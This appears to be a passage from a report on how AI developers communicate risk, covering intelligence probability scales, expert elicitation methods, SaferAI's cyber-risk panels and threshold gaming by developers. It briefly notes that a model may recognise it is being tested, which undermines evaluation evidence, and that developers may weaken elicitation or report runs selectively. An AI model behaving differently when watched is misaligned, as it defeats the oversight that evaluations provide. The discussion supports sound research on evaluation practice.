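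The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably about two years longer. Marchio found no document that explains why it ended, but its most powerful supporters, including Wilson, had left by late 1977. In interviews that year with 97 producers and readers of intelligence, nobody mentioned the percentages as an example to follow. Several analysts worried that the numbers made their hunches look more precise than they were. Don Mathis, another of the agency's analysts, thought the percentages hadn't always worked well because some analysts had too little training and nobody consistently tracked how often the judgments were right.

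Mathis's complaint is probably the more important one. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, and can correct themselves if their 70% forecasts come true only half the time. The agency copied their use of percentages but didn't have the same feedback. By 2015, it was telling its analysts not to use percentages.

### Seven words in Washington and seven in London

The US agencies returned to the question after they wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, set out their current rule in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203. British analysts use a similar scale called the probability yardstick. *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025) gives the midpoint of the range for each term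 on the yardstick.

| US term | US range | Nearest UK term | Midpoint of UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 2.5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 15% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 30% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 45% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Likely | 65% |
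| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 85% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 97.5% |

The two scales are similar, although "realistic possibility" and "roughly even chance" sound very different. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports summarise climate science for governments, uses many of the same words differently. Its "very unlikely" means less than 10%, so an event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" in an American intelligence report but only "unlikely" in a climate report. Its terms also overlap. "Likely" means above 66%, so it includes "very likely", which means above 90%.

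The forecasting tournament showed that rounding to the seven US bands loses very little accuracy for most forecasters. Getting the meaning across to readers is the harder problem.

### How sure, and how sure of that?

US analysts can also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. In the 2000s, the National Intelligence Council began adding a text box to its estimates to define these levels (reprinted in Marchio). High confidence generally means that the information is good or that the question allows a solid judgment. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but not good enough for a higher rating. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or fragmentary, or that analysts have serious concerns about their sources. ODNI's standard also bases confidence on the analysts' logic and their understanding of the topic.

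The standard also forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers had been mixing them up. For example, an analyst may not write "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely". Climate scientists routinely combine the two. *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* quotes a US government climate report that describes an increase in heat extremes as "virtually certain" and adds "high confidence" in brackets.

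The American rule hasn't ended the confusion. An internal study that ODNI released in 2024, based on information up to 2019, found that most agencies accepted the three confidence levels but disagreed about what should determine them. All looked mainly at source quality, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Analysts seemed to default to "moderate" in most products, which makes the rating nearly useless. One analyst complained of "trying to communicate on one scale concepts that require at least two scales". *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) cites a finding that US analysts used probability words to express how confident they were in their conclusions.

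The study gives a questionable example of a "nonsensical" statement, which is to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow and then express low confidence in that judgment. CIA director Michael Hayden told President Bush something similar in 2007 about a nuclear reactor in the Syrian desert. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Hayden had no real doubt that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, but he gave the judgment "low confidence" because his analysts couldn't find the rest of the programme, such as a plant for extracting the plutonium. Bush decided not to bomb the reactor because his policy required an imminent threat and he couldn't justify an attack on the basis of this judgment.

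Hayden's briefing made sense. A doctor can similarly be almost certain that a patient doesn't have a rare disease before running any tests, because hardly anyone has it. That probability is sensible even though it rests on very little evidence about this patient.

### When "unlikely" means "wait"

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might be able to help amateurs break into company networks. Its advisers think this is unlikely, and put the chance at 25%. If the model can do this, releasing it with ordinary safeguards will cause $100 million of damage. Stronger safeguards would prevent the damage but cost $30 million. The expected damage with ordinary safeguards is $25 million, which is less than the stronger safeguards cost. The stronger ones would be worth buying only if the chance were above 30%.

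If the advisers have high confidence, perhaps because they have already run large trials with amateurs, another month of testing might move their estimate to 23% or 27%. Neither result would change the decision, so the developer should release the model now with ordinary safeguards.

Now suppose they have low confidence because they have seen only a few quick tests. A month of proper trials has one chance in three of raising their estimate to 65% and two chances in three of lowering it to 5%. The average is still 25%. But after the trials, the developer would buy the safeguards for $30 million if the estimate rose and accept an expected loss of $5 million if it fell, for an average cost of about $13 million instead of $25 million. The developer should therefore run the trials first if they cost less than about $12 million, including the cost of the delay, whereas it should release without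 them if "unlikely" came with high confidence.

Low confidence is a reason to wait for more information only if it means that new information could change the estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that it can also mean that the available evidence is unreliable or that reasonable experts disagree. These three often go together, but not always. For example, nobody has good evidence about whether two great powers will be at war in ten years, and experts disagree about it, but there is no point in waiting because another month of study would barely change anyone's estimate.

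The hunt for Osama bin Laden illustrates the difference. In the autumn of 2010, analysts told President Obama that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and Obama asked for more information. By the following spring they still weren't sure. The leader of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance at 95%, and the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. But the agencies had run out of practical ways to learn more, and bin Laden might leave, so Obama ordered the raid. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's account, the main change was in how much the agencies could still find out. Waiting had carried little risk in the case of the Syrian reactor, which was years from producing material for a weapon.

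Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials could use these distinctions. They gave 223 national security officials descriptions of three decisions, including a hostage rescue. Each description included a probability, such as 60% or 75%, and separate statements about the evidence, the disagreement among analysts and whether further investigation could change the estimate. The researchers varied each statement at random, and all three influenced how the officials judged the decisions. In a second experiment, 1,000 members of the public distinguished the three when making their own forecasts. It helped that the distinctions were explained to them, which rarely happens in real reports. Friedman and Zeckhauser knew of no case in which officials had discussed all three.

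### What readers make of the words

A probability scale works only if readers know it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people, about half of them in Australia, eight statements from US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writer had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group saw only the words, the second could click on a link to the official table, the third could hover over the phrase to see its range, and the fourth saw the range in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

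The main measure was the overlap between a participant's range and the official one, divided by the total span of both. If someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15%, the two ranges would overlap by 10 percentage points out of a total span of 19, or 53%.

Mandel and Irwin (2021) objected in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* that this penalises people for being precise. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60% to 75%, which is entirely inside the official range, would get an agreement score of only 60%. They reanalysed the data, counting as disagreement only the part of a participant's range that fell outside the official one.

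| Format | Overlap, original measure | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range appears on hovering | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

Brackets performed clearly best on every measure. The table helped little, partly because fewer than half of the people who had the link ever clicked it, and those who did clicked it for only two of the eight statements on average. Agencies that define their terms on a separate page are therefore relying on definitions that most readers will ignore. Even when the range was printed in the text, nearly one in five of participants' best estimates fell outside it.

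People's best estimates varied more for negative phrases than for positive ones, with a standard deviation of about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". This is a problem for safety reports, which mostly need to say that something probably won't happen.

Wintle and colleagues summarise similar experiments that David Budescu and colleagues had already run with sentences from IPCC reports. In a nationally representative survey, people's best estimates matched the IPCC's definitions 21% of the time when they saw only the words, 19% when they also had a table and 30% when the numbers were in the text. In a later international study of the last two formats, the average overlap was 18.5% with a table and 33.6% with numbers in the text. Participants in that study opened the table only about one time in eight.

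The numbers in these studies are much lower than in the intelligence experiment, perhaps because the IPCC's overlapping terms are confusing. In the national survey, the average best estimate for "likely" was 54%, although the IPCC defines the term as at least 66%. Readers' interpretations also varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change. Wintle and colleagues found no such effect of politics on best estimates for intelligence reports, but people's views on AI might well affect how they read a developer's "unlikely".

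Professionals misread the words too. Dhami and colleagues asked 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets to interpret terms from the British yardstick. Their median for "remote chance" was 30%, though the yardstick's midpoint is 2.5%. Their median for "highly unlikely" was 10%, which reversed the order of the two lowest terms. For "realistic possibility" it was 60%, though the midpoint is 45%. They were reading in a second language, which probably made their interpretations less accurate, but many people also read AI developers' reports in a second language.

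Readers also take the same probability phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome is severe, according to evidence cited in *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture*. They may therefore assign a higher number to "unlikely" when it describes a catastrophe than when it describes a software fault.

Mandel and Irwin warn that someone who reads "likely (55–80%)" in a report may take the range as the analyst's own estimate for the event, when it only defines the word. An analyst whose real estimate is 75% to 85% doesn't fit neatly into either "likely" or "very likely". They suggest dropping the word and giving the analyst's own range. In their later experiment with 1,202 people, ranges alone and words with ranges both worked better than words alone.

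Analysts can get used to putting numbers next to probability phrases. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that did so from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its members resisted at first, but then accepted the numbers and paid more attention to the judgments behind them. According to Dhami, one reason for such resistance was that numbers make it easy to check an analyst's record, which is also a good reason for everyone else to want them.

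### "Very low risk" and "cannot rule out"

AI developers' safety reports contain many phrases of this kind. The table sorts some that earlier sections described.

| Phrase | Does it state a likelihood? | Does it state confidence? |
|---|---|---|
| "Very unlikely" that tests missed severe misalignment (Anthropic) | Yes: 5–20% on the US scale, under 10% on the IPCC's | No |
| "Somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe (Anthropic) | Roughly, but the term is on neither scale | No |
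| "Very low" risk (Anthropic) | No, because risk also depends on severity | No |
| "Cannot rule out" Critical capability (OpenAI) | Only that the chance isn't negligible | Only that the evidence doesn't settle the matter |
| Test results are not substantial evidence about alignment (Apollo Research) | No | Yes, low |

Anthropic's first two phrases are the most useful because each is about a definite claim. They also show how much the implied risk depends on the scale a reader uses. If a US intelligence officer reads "very unlikely" as 5–20% and "somewhat likely" as 55–80%, the chance that the safeguards fail is 20–45%. If every failure led to a catastrophe, the chance of one by this route would be between 1% and 9%, which hardly anyone would call "low". Anthropic probably has much smaller numbers in mind, but a reader can't tell from the words how much smaller.

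"Very low risk" leaves both the likelihood and the assessor's confidence unclear. It could describe a 3% chance of a minor incident or a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster, and the assessor could have studied the question for a year or a day. The intelligence scales would not help much with the one-in-a-million case, because the lowest US band starts at 1%. The IPCC uses "exceptionally unlikely" for anything below 1%. Wintle and colleagues suggest that fields dealing with rare events may need to reserve some words for very narrow bands such as 0–1%. Even that band is too wide for the worst AI risks, and developers would do better to give a number or a range.

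"Cannot rule out" is the phrase most likely to mislead, because intelligence agencies give it a special meaning. In its text box, the National Intelligence Council defines it as referring to an unlikely or remote event with consequences serious enough to mention. A US official who had learned this definition would have taken OpenAI's announcement of 7 August to mean that GPT-6 Astra probably wasn't at the Critical level. But OpenAI's wording sets no upper limit on the chance, and within a month the company believed that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's phrase is closer to Kent's "possible", which he used only when nobody could give odds. If OpenAI's advisers did have odds in mind in August, readers would have learned far more from seeing them.

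A clearer version, with invented numbers, might read: "We think there is about a 40% chance that the model meets the threshold. This estimate is based on a few days of automated tests, and expert testing over the next month could easily move it above 80% or below 10%." The first sentence gives the probability, and the second gives its basis and how much it could change, which helps the reader decide whether to wait for the expert testing.

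### Where AI is a different case

Developers can fix low confidence more often than intelligence analysts can, because they can test a model again with better tools. Kent's analysts often had to judge decisions that foreign leaders hadn't yet made, and they couldn't repeat past events to observe them with better instruments. When a developer's report gives low confidence, it should therefore include the cost of further testing.

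The developer also has a stake in the answer, because it earns money by releasing the model that its safety staff assess. Intelligence analysts don't normally sell what they assess, and ODNI's standard requires them to keep their judgments independent of political considerations. Vague words are more dangerous when a developer uses them, because it can choose "low" without committing itself to anything that later events could contradict.

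Most people who read a system card also can't ask its writers what a phrase means, whereas the planner who was puzzled by "serious possibility" could ask Kent, who had helped write it. The text of a system card therefore has to be clear on its own.

Some intelligence agencies lower their confidence when an adversary may have planted the evidence. AI developers face the same problem when a model recognises that it is being tested. A developer could then honestly report that misbehaviour is very unlikely on the evidence it has, but that it has low confidence in that evidence.

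## How do expert panels turn judgment into usable estimates?

A developer that wants to report "about a 40% chance" needs someone to estimate it. If two advisers make quick guesses, their answers may differ widely, and whoever writes the report can pick the one they prefer. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting estimates from experts when nobody has enough data to calculate them. Many versions descend from the Delphi method of the 1960s. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the Delphi method's core principles as repeated rounds of answers, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction.

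### Asking for the range first

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes one such procedure in detail. IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. The protocol grew out of biosecurity work for the Australian government, and researchers later tested it in the US forecasting tournament described earlier.

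The organisers begin by writing a question with a checkable answer. For example, they might replace "Could this model help amateurs hack companies?" with "If 100 amateurs each had this model for a week, how many would break into this test network?" A trial could answer the second question, even if nobody ever runs one.

Each expert then works alone and gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies within the range. The best guess comes after the range because people who start with one tend to stay too close to it. To compare experts who chose different levels of certainty, the organisers stretch or shrink every range to a common level, such as 80%. If an expert answers 5, 30, 12 and 60%, the low end becomes 12 − (12 − 5) × 80/60, or about 3, and the high end becomes 12 + (30 − 12) × 80/60, or 36.

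The experts next see everyone's answers under code names and discuss why the answers differ. They don't have to agree. The discussion is meant to expose misread questions and let the experts share evidence. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the organisers average these.

In one exercise, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the first answers were 0.5 or lower, but the exception raised the mean to 10.16. After discussion, three experts changed their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14. Using the median of the first answers would have removed most of the error without any discussion, since it was 0.5 or lower. But a median can't show whether the expert who gave the high answer misread the question or knew something the others didn't, so Hemming and colleagues want panels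 to discuss outliers before anyone discards them.

A later test on natural-resource questions, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), found that the pooled answer almost always beat individual experts and that discussion improved it further. The guide recommends recruiting 10 to 20 people, although groups gain little beyond 6 to 12. It also warns that experience, publications and reputation are very poor predictors of who will give good estimates. The best predictor is how well someone did on similar questions before.

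### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician based in the Netherlands, has been developing a way to use that record since the 1980s. In his "classical model", experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions from their own field. The experts don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the organisers do or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the expert is 90% sure the truth lies between the low and the high.

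The first score, statistical accuracy, is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly. That chance is about 7% if three of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, and about one in 110,000 if seven do. The second score, information, is higher when the ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight.

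Suppose three experts have accuracy scores of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.00001, and information scores of 1, 2 and 3. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.00003. If the cut-off excludes the third expert, the first gets 83% of the weight and the second gets 17%. The third gets no weight, even though they gave the narrowest ranges and would sound the most authoritative in a meeting.

In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate across 33 applications of the classical model.

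Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when scored on the same questions that set the weights, but that test favours them. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) instead set the weights on 80% of the calibration questions and scored the panels on the rest, and performance weights won in 26 of the 33. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the record to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions, and performance weights won in 42. Cooke devised the method and co-wrote both reviews, but the data are public. In an early check by another researcher, Clemen, performance weights won in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

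The weighted panels outperformed the equal-weight panels mainly by giving narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, their average accuracy score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for the equal-weight panels. A perfect assessor would average 0.5.

Asking experts for ranges also improves the panel's single best estimate. Averaging the experts' middle values gives a typical error 1.46 times as large as combining their full distributions with equal weights and taking the middle of the result, and 1.65 times as large as doing the same with performance-based weights. Cooke and colleagues call these improvements of 46% and 65%, but the error falls by 32% and 39%. Most of the gain therefore comes from asking for ranges and combining the full distributions with equal weights, which needs no calibration questions. This matters for a developer short of time, because Hanea and Nane call the full method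 "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

### Combining 2%, 10% and 40%

Suppose three equally trusted experts put the chance of some harm at 2%, 10% and 40%. There are several ways to combine these. The geometric mean of the odds converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the three together, takes the cube root and converts back:

odds = (0.0204 × 0.1111 × 0.6667)^(1/3) ≈ 0.115, so p ≈ 0.115 / 1.115 ≈ 10.3%

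| Rule | Combined estimate | If the lowest answer were 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.3% | 16.7% |
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 10.3% | 2.4% |

The mean makes sense if we think one of the experts is right but don't know which. More than three quarters of it comes from the expert who said 40%, and it hardly changes when the lowest answer falls a hundredfold. The geometric mean changes much more, which is useful if the expert has good reasons for saying 0.02% but misleading if they are overconfident. The median is unaffected by how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. If a precaution is justified when the estimate is above 15%, the choice of rule determines whether the developer takes it, so the developer should choose the rule before seeing the answers.

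Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can produce a range that none of them believes. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6. The standard IDEA procedure uses this method because it is simple. In 18 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, ranges averaged this way failed a test of statistical accuracy at the usual 5% level. In the example above, averaging the experts' probabilities instead would give a distribution that covers both ranges.

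Now suppose the developer publishes only a label, with "low" below 5%, "medium" from 5% to 25% and "high" above 25%. All three rules give "medium", as they would for a panel whose members all said 10%. But the three experts would have chosen "low", "medium" and "high", and readers couldn't tell from the label that one of them considers the harm 20 times as likely as another does.

### From hacking exercises to malware

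Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, have used expert panels to estimate what a model's test scores imply for real attacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) started with one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group has tricked its way into a large company and wants to develop and install malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts estimated the chance if the group used a model and a given exercise from Cybench was the hardest that model could solve. Cybench is a benchmark that records how long the fastest human team took on each task.

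The two-hour workshop followed the IDEA protocol, with 15 minutes per exercise, and the experts held discussions in two separate groups. The table shows the final answers of the five experts who gave usable estimates throughout.

| Fastest human time on the hardest exercise the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% |
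| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

The experts nearly agreed about weak models but split into two groups over strong ones. Group A reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them greatly. Group B thought the exercises were isolated puzzles, whereas real malware work involves many connected problems. They also thought few criminals know how to get the most out of a model.

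The five final answers for the hardest exercise have a mean of 58%, but each answer is more than ten points away from it. Murray and colleagues summarise the chance with a model that masters the benchmark as 40–65%, a range that contains none of the five answers. The answers form two clusters, one below that range and one above it, and reporting both would have been more accurate.

Discussion may have made the experts look more certain than they should have been. On the four-hour exercise, Group A's answers ran from 40% to 60% before discussion and from 55% to 60% afterwards. If the organisers had invited only one group, they would have seen close agreement on either a large effect or a small one, depending on the group. Some of the differences may also come from unclear details in the question. Participants asked how well defended the company was, how much time the attackers had and whether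 the model could solve the exercise every time or just once.

### From malware to dollars

The SaferAI team then tried to estimate the total damage. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), expected yearly damage is

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

and the chance of success is itself a product of the chances of completing each step, given the previous ones. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that a direct link between test scores and risk would be preferable, but that for now the team relies on experts, as the nuclear industry does.

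Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached estimated the factors for ransomware attacks on small firms. A full set of estimates covered ten factors at five levels of AI ability, which made 50 best guesses, each with a range and reasons. A computer then repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. Drawing all the values from one expert at a time keeps the disagreement between experts in the final result.

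The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. For quantities, the spread also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of the contrast may be an artefact, because probabilities can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. A few very bad simulations also pulled the experts' mean, or "expected", total damage so high that at least three quarters of the simulations came out below it.

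Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average should arguably have given wider ranges. Some did, but the correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.80. One expert apparently overlooked the starting figure and gave an estimate three times lower than the figure for a world without AI.

For the other eight attack scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts. On the ransomware scenario, these simulated experts stayed within 6% of the human estimates of probabilities on average, but gave quantities up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if two of the three quantities are 70% too low, the total is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of what it should be. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. The simulated experts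 also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable model, contrary to their instructions. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still wanted to explore simulated experts because real ones are scarce and expensive. They left open whether superforecasters could estimate how much a model helps with a specific step in an attack.

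Panels can be larger when the questions are broader. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts and asked them how likely a wide range of AI risks were to cause different severities of harm over five years. Of those experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

### Cyber thresholds as networks of probabilities

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues propose using expert estimates, test results and incident data to set thresholds. They criticise developers' current thresholds for treating a model as safe on one side of a line and risky on the other, and for relying on vague terms such as "meaningful" help. They also think high, medium and low labels are too coarse to show small changes in what AI can do.

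They suggest a Bayesian network instead. This is a diagram in which each variable has a set of possible states with probabilities, and arrows show which variables affect which. Their main case is phishing, where attackers use deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. They cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in messages from an automated AI system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the phishing messages people receive are as good as the AI system's. The chance that a message gets a click is

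0.6 × 54% + 0.4 × 12% ≈ 37%

If new evidence raises the 60% to 90%, the result rises to about 50%. An analyst can also work backwards through the network. With the original figures, if someone clicks, the chance that the message was a good one is 32.4/37.2, or 87%. A full network would have many more variables, such as how quickly defenders adapt, and the analyst could see which of them affects the result most.

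The proposal keeps categories but gives each one a probability. The final variable might have the states Low, Medium, High and Intolerable, and a report might read "70% Medium, 20% High, 10% Intolerable". This shows the doubt that a single label would hide. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that society still has to decide what counts as intolerable.

The proposal's suggestion to weight experts by their confidence in their own estimates where data are sparse seems unwise. Cooke's results show that many experts give ranges that are too narrow, so this could give the most influence to the most overconfident experts. It would be safer to base the weights on calibration questions.

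### Events that have never happened

Critics of such estimates can point out that nobody has a track record on unprecedented events, such as an engineered pandemic, so nobody can check a panel's calibration on them.

Calibration questions answer part of this by testing whether experts know the limits of their knowledge. Cooke and colleagues checked whether the differences between experts were luck by randomly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel. If nobody had lasting skill, the shuffled panels would have looked like the real ones. The real panels had much larger differences between good and bad assessors, which chance would produce less than once in about a million tries. This shows that skill carries over between questions with known answers, but researchers rarely get to observe the quantities a panel was convened to estimate. That the skill also carries over to those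 quantities is an assumption, and a bold one for a catastrophe.

Breaking an event into steps lets researchers test more of it. They can measure whether novices complete a harmless laboratory task more often with a model's help, even though they can't stage a pandemic. Panels still have to guess at the other steps, and errors in those guesses multiply. If an attack has five steps and a panel gives each a 60% chance of success when the true chance is 50%, its estimate for the whole attack will be about 2.5 times too high.

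The objection is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cyber panels have decades of breach reports and records of software flaws, while biology panels have to reason about attacks that haven't occurred. It therefore recommends including experts in biological weapons and biodefence, as well as people who can interpret the tests, and training them in calibration.

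A group that decides "holistically" that a model is High is judging events without a track record, just as a group that gives numbers is. With numbers for each step, critics can at least say which one they dispute. The lack of a track record is a good reason to publish a panel's scores on calibration questions next to its estimate.

### When the spread is the finding

A panel's average is a fair summary when the answers form one cluster and the remaining differences look like noise. If an expert's answer is far from the others because they misread the question, the organisers should correct the mistake and ask again. The SaferAI workshop team had to exclude two people's answers because of such misreadings.

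When experts still disagree after discussion and can explain why, the spread of their estimates is the main result, especially if the high and low estimates call for different decisions. Hemming and colleagues recommend publishing every expert's final estimate along with the average. The malware panel could usefully report, "Estimates ranged from 38% to 75%, in two clusters, because the experts disagree about whether hacking exercises resemble real attacks."

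Murray and colleagues conclude that more exercises of the same kind won't narrow the range of estimates. They recommend trials in which people attempt something close to the real task with and without a model. When the panel met, a model that could solve the hardest exercises was hypothetical. AI models have since come close to full marks on exercises of this type, so researchers could now run the trial and find out which group was nearer the truth.

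## Does a cut-off invite gaming, and do continuous scores avoid it?

A trial would settle the malware question only if the people running it reported whatever they found. A developer often has a reason to prefer one result, because a score on the wrong side of a threshold can mean months of extra security work or a late release. Threshold gaming means changing the test, the score or the threshold so that the result falls on the preferred side.

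### What five points are worth

Take again a model that would solve 62% of hacking tasks of some kind, and a developer that must add stronger safeguards, costing $30 million, if the model solves at least 60 of the 100 tasks in a test. The model has about a 30% chance of scoring below 60. If the testers use slightly worse prompts and the model's true rate drops to 57%, that chance rises to about 69%. The worse prompts save the developer about $12 million on average.

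The same five-point drop would be worth nothing for models that solve 85% or 30% of the tasks, because it would be unlikely to move either one across the cut-off.

Suppose instead that there is no threshold and the developer has to spend $500,000 on safeguards for each task the model solves. Scoring five points lower would then save $2.5 million for any model. Every developer would have a small incentive to game the score, whereas a cut-off creates a large incentive for the few whose models are near it. Outsiders are also least likely to notice gaming near a cut-off, because a model there could fall on either side without it.

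These sums are invented, but *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes real pressure of this kind at Anthropic. Under the old version of the policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have required the company to pause or slow down unilaterally. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. He was using the pressure as an argument for the rewrite, but he is unlikely to have invented something so awkward for his employer.

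### Lowering the score

The easiest way to get a low score is to put less effort into capability elicitation. A clumsy prompt or a small computing budget is enough to produce a low score, while a high score is hard to fake unless the answers have leaked. A team can do this without lying, by no longer improving its prompts once the score is where the company wants it.

The developer can report results selectively without weakening the tests. For example, it could test the model five times, each time on 100 new tasks of the same kind, and then choose what to publish.

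| What the developer publishes | Average published score | Chance that it is below 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The only run it made | 62 | 30% |
| The lowest of five runs | 56 | 84% |
| The average of five runs | 62 | 17% |
| The highest of five runs | 68 | 0.3% |

The lowest run is a real result from a proper test, and an error range wouldn't reveal that the developer had picked it from five. The 95% range around 56 out of 100 is 46% to 65%, which includes the true rate of 62%. The developer could also put the 56 in its safety report and the 68, from the same five runs, in an advertisement to security companies.

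Selecting among the five runs gains less if they all use the same tasks and the model reliably solves the same ones, because the scores then hardly vary. Selection can also happen unintentionally. Testers who get a 64 may look for a fault in the set-up and rerun the test, then accept a 58 without checking. Repeating the test until the score is below 60 will take only about three runs on average.

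### Pupils near the pass mark and results near significance

Schools and scientific journals have used cut-offs for much longer than AI developers, and researchers have studied the effects.

Under the No Child Left Behind law, US schools faced penalties if too few of their pupils reached a "proficient" score. A school therefore benefited from lifting a pupil just over the mark, but not from improving a very weak pupil who would still fall short of it. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, studied Chicago, which introduced a similar scheme of its own in 1996 and came under the law in 2002. They compared pupils' scores after each reform with those of earlier pupils who had started from similar results. Reading and maths scores rose noticeably in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest pupils. The pass mark differed between grades and years, and the results suggest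 teachers shifted their attention towards whichever pupils were close to it.

In Chicago, the pupils in the middle really did score higher, and nobody had to falsify anything. The harm came from how schools divided their effort among pupils. An AI developer could similarly spend its safety budget on the one area where its model is about to cross a cut-off, and neglect another where the model crossed the cut-off a year ago and keeps getting more dangerous.

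Scientific publishing is closer to the example of the five runs. In many fields, researchers call a result significant if its p-value, the chance of seeing something at least as extreme when there is no real effect, is below 0.05. Abel Brodeur and three co-authors collected about 50,000 tests published in three leading economics journals. They found fewer p-values than expected between 0.10 and 0.25, and more than expected just below 0.05. The missing results amounted to 10–20% of the barely significant ones. Brodeur and his co-authors think researchers tried several versions of an analysis and chose one that gave a significant result.

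AI safety tests have produced far too few results to check for the same bunching. If ten scores fell within five points of a threshold and eight of them were on the convenient side, luck alone would produce a split at least that favourable about one time in 18. The biology scores in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra show no sign of bunching, since the model missed all four indicative thresholds by a clear margin. However, OpenAI's advisers weigh all the evidence together, so the company could keep a model out of a category without changing any score.

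### Moving the line

Developers set their own thresholds and can change them. They can also change what they must do when a model crosses one, which has much the same effect.

According to its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) amended a footnote on 14 May 2025 about ASL-3 security, the standard that protects a model's weights from theft. Before the change, the only insiders explicitly excluded from the threats the standard covers were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new footnote excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4 would be its first model under ASL-3.

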